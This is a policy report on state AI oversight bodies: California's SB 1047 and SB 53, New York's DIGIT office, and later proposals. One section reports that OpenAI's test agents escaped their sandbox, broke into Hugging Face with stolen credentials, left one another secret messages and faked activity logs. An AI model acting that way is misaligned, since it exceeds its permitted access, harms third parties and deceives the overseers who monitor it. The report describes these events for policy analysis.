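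Wiener also had to consider Newsom, who could veto the bill. A spokesperson for the governor told the Los Angeles Times that his office did not usually comment on pending bills, so any view it shared privately about the Division would not have been public.

Redundancy is the least convincing explanation, because neither GovOps nor the Attorney General had a staff of AI specialists, and no other body was doing the public reporting that the amendments dropped.

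The committee does not have to publish its reasoning for suspense-file decisions. Calvin said Wiener's office and the sponsors had worked with committee staff on the changes Anthropic requested, but there is no public record of whether Wiener offered to give up the Division or Wicks made its removal a condition of passing the bill. There is also no record of whether the committee had set a limit on the bill's cost, or whether it would have kept a cheaper Division. Wicks spoke only generally to reporters after the hearing, saying she wanted guardrails that did not stifle innovation.

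### Whether opponents changed their minds

Anthropic moved from opposing the bill as written to cautious approval, without formally endorsing it. Labenz went further, saying by late August that he would sign the bill if he were governor. He had been ready to withdraw his tentative support because he thought an earlier version gave too much power to a state board. He called the removed body the "frontier model board", but the Board was still in the bill, so he evidently meant the Division.

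Most organized opponents still opposed the bill after the amendments. A business coalition's *Floor Alert* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), issued after the amendments, acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training but did not mention the Division's removal. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated on 6 September that the amendments had touched only "the edges of the bill". In May the coalition had estimated that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, including the cost of the Division. In September it gave the same range but attributed it to lost tax revenue.

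Eight of the ten associations that had signed the May letter also signed the September letter, along with six new ones. SIIA did not sign it, but had already asked for a veto in a separate letter with the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA (2024)). The venture capital association signed the September letter and sent its own veto request six days later (NVCA (2024)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for a veto, arguing mainly that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

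The think tanks were a little more generous. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition letter dated 27 August, credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith but said its basic approach was still wrong. Ball also thought the bill had improved, according to Labenz, but did not support it.

In a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the Assembly, members of Congress Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new requirement for public reporting but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They now raised a concern, close to the old debate about the Division, that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulators to protect their own position. Moving the work to GovOps did not rule this out.

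Some open-source advocates denied that the Division had been removed. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, claimed that legislators had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. That was wrong, since the July text had contained both bodies. A stronger argument would have been that GovOps inherited the Division's main powers. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and the open-source community.

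OpenAI announced its opposition after the amendments and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. An objection to state regulation would have applied whether or not the bill included the Division.

The amendments did not satisfy everyone who wanted stronger regulation. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures were "too performative" for the compliance burden they imposed.

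## The veto and the division of duties under SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without rejecting the idea of an AI supervisor. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same author, which gives some of the Division's proposed duties to three existing state bodies and does not assign the rest. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

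### What the governor objected to

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in a summary of the bill, as "a state entity" that would "oversee the development of these models". This exaggerated the Board's role, since it could only approve or refuse what GovOps wrote. Newsom did not criticize its cost, powers or membership.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill used a model's size to judge its risk. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict rules to large models even when they performed simple tasks.

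If anything, this objection strengthens the case for a specialist office. A developer can count the operations it used in training, but a state that wanted to regulate by actual risk would need people able to judge whether a small model is dangerous.

Newsom also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". He did not discuss the clause that would have let GovOps reset the computing thresholds every year with the Board's approval. The clause would have addressed only part of his complaint, because GovOps could have changed the number of operations but could not have replaced computing power with a different test.

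Newsom agreed with Wiener on the need for regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute and risk analyses that his own agencies were already doing as sources of expertise. This may hint that he preferred existing bodies, but he did not argue the point. Nothing in the veto message suggests that removing the Division made him more willing to sign the bill.

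### The Working Group's advice

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

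The group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would manage their own risks, and the state would make them disclose enough for others to check. It wanted more information about how developers acquire data, secure their models, test them before release and track their effects afterward. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

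They proposed a government-run incident-reporting system, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They wanted the findings shared with agencies that already had authority over the harm in question.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not call for a new AI agency and left the legislature to choose who would receive developers' reports. It relied heavily on independent evaluators for verification. That is a reasonable way to get expertise the state cannot afford to hire, but government officials still have to read the evaluators' findings and decide what to do about them.

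The group partly agreed with Newsom on thresholds. They thought training compute was the most practical of the cost-based measures but advised combining it with other measures.

### Who does what under SB 53

SB 53 kept SB 1047's size test. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves most of its duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed it anyway, so his main objection to SB 1047, its reliance on size, cannot by itself explain why only one of the bills became law. The bills differed more in how much the state could demand.

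Under SB 53, a large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the other main duties as assessing risks, publishing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. The developer does not have to convince anyone that a model is safe before releasing it.

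SB 53 divides the state's duties among three bodies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates disaster response, receives incident reports. The Department of Technology, where SB 1047 would originally have placed the Division, sends the legislature recommended changes to the law's definitions each year. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The table compares this arrangement with the Division's tasks in the July text of SB 1047.

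| The Division's task | Who does it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Receive safety plans before training | Nobody; large developers publish their frameworks |
| Receive sworn certifications and summarize them yearly | Nobody; developers file none |
| Receive incident reports | Cal OES |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Cal OES, as yearly totals from 2027 |
| Reset the computing thresholds | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
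| Write safety guidance | Nobody |
| Advise auditors on method | Nobody; developers need not hire auditors |
| Request records from cloud providers | Nobody |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Nobody |
| Advise the governor on AI emergencies | Nobody by name, though Cal OES handles emergencies generally |

Cal OES also has a task that the Division never had. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statute, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires these every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests.

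The most important gap in SB 53 is that no one has to read the published frameworks and check whether companies follow them. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but the Attorney General has to learn of the violation first, probably from a whistleblower, a journalist or an outside researcher. The Division would have had to review developers' filings every year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group also thought the law was too hard to update. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature must pass another bill to adopt it. The Division could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation.

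Cal OES can make its own regulations on one subject. According to the law's text published by CounselStack, a legal database, it may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers may then comply with those instead. The same section requires it to send its yearly report to the legislature and the governor, without trade secrets or anything that would compromise security.

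### What legislators dropped in 2025

SB 53 was closer to SB 1047 in the summer of 2025 than in its final form. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The committee presented this as a way to carry out the Working Group's recommendation on third-party assessment. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give what the committee called a nascent industry time to grow, whereas SB 1047's final text would have started them in 2026.

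The July draft also gave the Attorney General a larger role, including publishing an annual summary of incident and whistleblower reports. Both the draft and the final law omitted SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The draft would have required them only to disclose their shutdown arrangements. Critics had called SB 1047's shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group.

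SB 53 lost its audit requirement in September. The California Legislature's floor analysis dates the main Assembly amendments to 5 September and shows incident reports going to Cal OES from then on. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version also replaced the Attorney General's power to write rules with recommendations from the Department of Technology. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the late changes as an effort to address opposition. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments, though it had never fully endorsed SB 1047.

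The committee delayed audits because of a shortage of auditors, but that does not justify abolishing them, since the 2030 date already allowed for the shortage. More likely, legislators wanted a bill Newsom would sign and gave up audits because they went furthest beyond disclosure.

### The first year

The reporting channel has existed since SB 53 took effect, but the state has published little about the reports it has received. Under the law, Cal OES's first public report and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are not due until January 2027. Throughout 2026, the public has therefore had the companies' own documents but no official account of them.

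An early dispute showed the effect of having no specialist agency to interpret developers' frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this. The two sides disagreed about how to read the framework, which OpenAI had written. The Division could have asked for a clearer text or advised the Attorney General on its meaning. SB 53 gives no agency that job, and it is harder to show that a developer has broken a vague framework.

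Some experts on SB 53 have taken jobs in state government, and others at AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, lists one contributor who has since joined Cal OES. Cuéllar, who also worked on the study, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project and had earlier criticized SB 1047, is at OpenAI. One hire could make a real difference at an office new to the subject, but one person is a small share of the people in California who know the law well.

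The study treats SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. It leaves the state to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The lack of such information had become an obvious weakness by the time they published.

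### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Agents running on them escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July.

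Cal OES did not treat the break-in as reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted a spokesperson as saying the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Most of what the public knows about the break-in came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit.

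The definition explains the result. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

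The break-in involved a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the attack did far less harm than that.

The best argument for requiring a report rested on the clause on deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. The state would still have had to find that the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. A specialist office might at least have pressed OpenAI for the evidence before deciding.

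Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill required a report when the risk of critical harm increased, even without an injury. OpenAI could have argued that one break-in without mass damage did not raise the risk of a $500 million loss, but it would have taken a considerable legal risk by staying silent.

Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, made a related point about audits. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to report on the developer's internal controls, although a first audit might not have come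 in time or found the problem.

It is harder to argue that the Division itself would have prevented the attack, since it would have had no power to inspect developers. Its advantage would have come in the weeks afterward, when it could have compared the company's full protocol with what happened and had specialists read the incident report.

The break-in led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, to ask California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would fit the Hugging Face attack closely but might miss an agent that disabled its developer's own monitoring.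 Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Wiener in 2024 to reconsider SB 1047, told Mission Local that she did not regret opposing the bill.

### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November 2026 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from conduct he considers unlawful. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

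Bonta brought the case under older laws. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The unfair competition law can also cover conduct that violates another statute, so a proven violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but the introduction does not rely on such a violation.

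Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 well. Bonta says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But the older laws are more useful to him because they let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 for a harmful violation involving a newly trained covered model would have been at least $10 million.

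The complaint also shows how little information the state received through ordinary filings. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His lawyers therefore had to go to court for facts that a regulator with routine access to incident reports might already have had.

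### AI expertise in the Attorney General's office

SB 69, another bill from the same legislative session, would have built AI expertise inside the Attorney General's office, placing specialists with the lawyers who bring cases. It called for 28 posts at a cost of about $7 million a year. That falls within the $5 million to $10 million that legislators had expected the Division and its Board to cost before the state rejected them in 2024.

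SB 69 appears not to have become law. It was not among the state's current AI safety laws that Moses (2026) listed on 17 November in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Bonta has pursued the idea without the bill. The Criterion AI, a commentary site, cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that he was creating an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Specialists there would help with enforcement but would not fill the gap in guidance, because companies would find it awkward to ask for compliance advice from the office that decides whom to sue.

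### Newsom's change of course

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The order directed agencies to study mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. It also sped up work on two new auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires developers to be audited.

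GovOps, which would have inherited the Division's writing duties under SB 1047, produced the resulting recommendations in November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), GovOps recommended that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These powers would go well beyond those SB 1047 would have given the Division.

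Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house approve it as urgent, so a bill passed in 2027 without that vote would not apply until 2028.

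## AI supervisors created or proposed since the veto

New York opened a dedicated AI office in 2026. That year, California lawmakers designed a new AI commission, then dropped it and gave the work to GovOps, much as they had done with the Frontier Model Division in 2024. A proposed ballot initiative went further than New York's office or the California lawmakers' plan, with a commission that could delay new AI capabilities. The table compares these bodies with the Division.

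| | Division (SB 1047, July 2024) | DIGIT (New York) | AI Safety Commission (California initiative) | Standards and Safety Commission (SB 813, June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | GovOps, under the Board | Department of Financial Services | None; an independent state entity | Business and Consumer Services Agency |
| Filings from developers | Safety protocols, certifications, incident reports | Ownership disclosures, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Registrations, protection plans, notices of capability expansions | None |
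| Rule-writing | Computing thresholds, plus nonbinding guidance | Reporting and disclosure | Regulations, capability threshold, criteria for expansions | Standards for voluntary audits |
| Power to stop a model | None | None on safety grounds | Yes | None |
| Funding | Developers' fees | Assessments on large developers | Fees, assessments and penalties | No fees |
| Outcome | Removed, August 2024 | Open; enforcement starts January 2027 | Not law | Removed before passage, summer 2026 |

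### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies to roughly the same companies as SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

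The original RAISE Act gave New York's Attorney General access to developers' unredacted safety protocols, but amendments created an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive developers' reports instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. By contrast, California's 2024 amendments had moved the filings from a new office to the Attorney General.

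In January 2026 Hochul proposed a broader role for the office, which would enforce several of the state's AI laws (Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026)). It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives it these tasks:

- It receives critical safety incident reports from developers within 72 hours, must review them, and may also review reports from the public.
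- It receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
- It collects a disclosure statement from each large developer every two years, naming its main owners and contacts, and publishes a list of the companies that have filed.
- From 2028 it publishes a yearly report with anonymized incident data and recommended changes to the law.

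A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify Cal OES. DIGIT must also consider passing incident reports and summaries to the Attorney General, who can sue. SB 1047's final text had no such link between GovOps and the Attorney General.

DIGIT does not receive developers' safety frameworks automatically, and no one in New York is required to check whether companies follow them. But the law lets DIGIT write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, including one that would make developers submit their frameworks and information-sharing plans. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this rulemaking authority broad, but while DIGIT can require more documents, it has no stated power to decide what precautions a developer must take. It also cannot change the 10^26 threshold.

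DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter for an event like the Hugging Face break-in. New York's definition of a critical safety incident is nearly identical to California's, so an attack that hurt nobody would raise the same doubts about whether a developer had to report it. Cal OES had to apply the definition as it stood, but DIGIT could arguably require reports on a wider range of events. A developer might challenge such a rule as rewriting the definition.

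The law forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of DIGIT's costs. This requirement resembles a license, but DIGIT cannot reject a complete statement because it considers a model dangerous. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a developer fails to send a required document.

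Under the law, developers pay all of DIGIT's costs in "pro rata shares". The law does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else, so DIGIT's parent department will have to decide. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the bill's sponsor, presented the fee-funded office as one of the law's improvements on California's.

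DIGIT is still very small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before enforcement was due to begin. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits an office whose first job is to collect filings. Judging whether a company's risk assessment is sound will take people who understand the models, and DIGIT will face the same competition for them that California expected.

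The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit, which will also develop policy and help other investigators in her office (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York will therefore have specialists in both offices, while SB 1047's final text provided for none in either.

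### Why New York kept an office

The clearest difference between the two states is the governor's support. Newsom said nothing publicly about the Division, and Wiener had to guess what would make the bill acceptable to him. Hochul negotiated the final text of the RAISE Act herself and then promoted the office in her most prominent speech of the year. Legislators did not have to fear that she would refuse to sign the bill if they kept the office in it.

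The office was also part of a bargain in which developers gained a good deal. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million. The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. DIGIT, which collects disclosures, is much less threatening to developers than the Division, whose guidance might have helped a court decide whether a developer had been careless. Anthropic's main complaint about the Division, that its opinions could shape what companies had to do, barely applies to DIGIT.

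Some of the industry welcomed the proposal for DIGIT. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York, had praised the RAISE Act's alignment with California's law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC (2025)). In January, Tech:NYC (2026) called the DIGIT proposal "forward-thinking" and said that businesses needed the consistent framework it would provide. This was one line in a friendly response to a governor's speech, so it is weak evidence that companies wanted the office, though it suggests they did not think the office was worth opposing.

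The host department probably helped as well. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, charges them for the cost of supervision and requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Adding a small group of AI companies to that system was a small change. GovOps and the Department of Technology, the two hosts considered for the Division, mostly manage the state government's own operations.

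New York's Senate passed the amendments 58–1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, but that margin explains little about the different outcomes in the two states, because the California Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32–1 with the Division in it. The Division ran into trouble later, once opponents had organized and an appropriations committee had estimated its cost.

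### The plan to strengthen DIGIT

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second version at the end of October 2026. Under it, DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or for automated AI research when that is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activity or restrict a model's deployment in New York. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) lists several new duties for developers too:

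- quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they have automated;
- a report within 72 hours of a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research;
- evaluation of their safety practices and risk assessments by independent examiners whom the state licenses.

The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. This would include developers that have not yet sold anything, which the current law's revenue test can miss.

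Ben Snyder, director of state policy at the advocacy group Encode AI, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies will be "able to run circles around them". He pointed to the brief, limited access outside researchers had when investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

Critics of the Division had warned that a new office would expand its reach, and New York's proposal partly supports their concern. DIGIT had barely begun hiring when legislators proposed giving it control over computing power. But the critics feared that the Division would widen its own powers, whereas in New York legislators proposed the expansion openly after a serious incident, and they would have to pass it. The bill was easier to write because DIGIT already existed, so legislators could add to its duties instead of designing a new supervisor. New York's two-year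 legislative session ends in December 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

### The proposed California AI Safety Commission

The strongest supervisor proposed in California was an independent commission, in a ballot initiative filed with the Attorney General as number 25-0034. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed the initiative on 20 January. The commission would have had seven appointed members with expertise in areas such as AI technology, AI safety, the economics of technological change or corporate governance.

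Every company covered by the measure would have had to register and submit a "protection plan" dealing with safety risks, loss of human control and worker displacement. The commission would have certified companies each year based on the best practices it had seen, and could have changed or revoked a certification. Companies would have had to give notice before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances. It could also have conducted investigations, certified outside evaluators and issued emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm.

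The Division would have had none of these powers. It would have received certifications that companies wrote about themselves, while under the initiative the state would have issued them. The initiative's mandate was also wider because it covered jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. Including jobs might have attracted labor support, but the same seven people would have had to judge both whether a model could help build a weapon and whether it would eliminate clerical jobs.

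The commission would have set the capability threshold that helped determine which companies it regulated. Critics had objected to the Division's similar power over computing thresholds, which was limited by a fixed cost floor. The initiative limited the commission's power through tests of company size based on factors such as valuation, capital raised or spending.

Its penalties would have been far heavier than SB 53's. For certain violations, the commission could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its revenue from California, or $400 million for a company with $2 billion in such revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Executives could have been personally fined up to $1 million for certain knowing violations and imprisoned for two to six years for specified willful conduct. Some private individuals and organizations could also have sued.

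The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the estimate for the Division and the Board. Companies would have paid through registration fees and an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent of their revenue from California, or in some cases a charge based on their research spending in the state. At 0.5 percent, the companies would have needed a combined $6 billion in California revenue for the assessment to raise $30 million.

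The initiative also covered the commission's start-up costs, which SB 1047's July text had not done for the Division. If registration fees fell short, the State Controller could have lent the commission up to $10 million from the General Fund. The commission would have had three years from its first annual assessments to repay the loan with interest.

The Legislative Analyst reviews an initiative before its supporters may collect signatures, so the January letter does not show how much public support the measure had. The measure evidently did not become law, because in November 2026 GovOps was still recommending that the state acquire emergency shutdown powers like those the commission would have had.

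### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither created a new state body, although SB 813 had proposed one for much of the year. The bill's history resembles that of the Division.

In 2025, the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified. The successive summaries reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators replaced this plan with a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations", outside auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. In January 2026 the bill placed the commission in GovOps, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June the bill placed it in the new Business and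 Consumer Services Agency.

The agency named as host in June was a better fit than GovOps because it was created to regulate businesses and protect consumers, and its first secretary, Rohit Chopra, had run the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission made up of two business representatives, an academic, a civil society representative, a worker representative, the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board. The commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors, one for checking that an AI system met state law and a stricter one for systems that went well beyond it.

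Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, and several AI safety groups supported the commission. CalChamber opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and the other fields that use AI, and that the bill did not say whether the commission's standards had to go through the state's normal rulemaking process. The first objection was stronger than CalChamber's objection to the Division, because the commission would have covered every kind of AI rather than only the largest models. The committee responded by suggesting more staff or specialist working groups.

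By the end of August, the commission had been removed and GovOps had its remaining duties. Cost and CalChamber's objections are both plausible reasons. The Senate had approved an earlier version 31–7 and accepted the final one 37–0, whereas in 2024 opposition in the Senate had grown after the Division's removal. SB 813 had become a voluntary scheme that gave companies little to oppose, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two bills.

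The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for the verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. An organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. GovOps must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If they do, they can mention the audit in a lawsuit over harm, where it is relevant but not conclusive. This is a much weaker benefit than the presumption in the 2025 version.

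*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, says the bill creates a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 adds a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency (CIO Dive).

The arrangement is close to the first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, under which the Division would have accredited auditors but no developer would have had to hire them. Two and a half years later, GovOps has much the same job, with no dedicated staff or fees to pay for it. One reason to start with accreditation comes from the Assembly committee's analysis, which concluded that earlier audit requirements had failed mainly because nobody had settled who could conduct an audit, by what standards, or how to keep auditors independent. Settling those questions first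 makes a later requirement easier to pass, but auditors may be slow to train and invest if no company has to hire them.

### Illinois and Virginia

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the three state frontier AI laws enacted by October. It resembles California's SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a step California has avoided. Auditors report on whether the company has complied and whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, much as SB 1047's auditors would have. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer publishes a summary. According to the California committee, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

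Illinois's approach shows that legislators can require audits without creating a new AI office. But it leaves auditors less supervised than under SB 1047's final text, which would have had GovOps write binding rules for them. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist for this kind of work.

A Virginia bill, as introduced, would have had the state's information technology agency license AI verification organizations, with help from an advisory board on AI safety (VPAP's *Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026)). The version that became law instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system would be feasible, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

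### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the federal AI Safety Institute, a basis in law and a supervisory role. According to the California committee's summary, the center would license verification organizations, set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings, refer problems to the U.S. Attorney General and publish summaries of audit results. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organization to check their compliance twice a year and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate.

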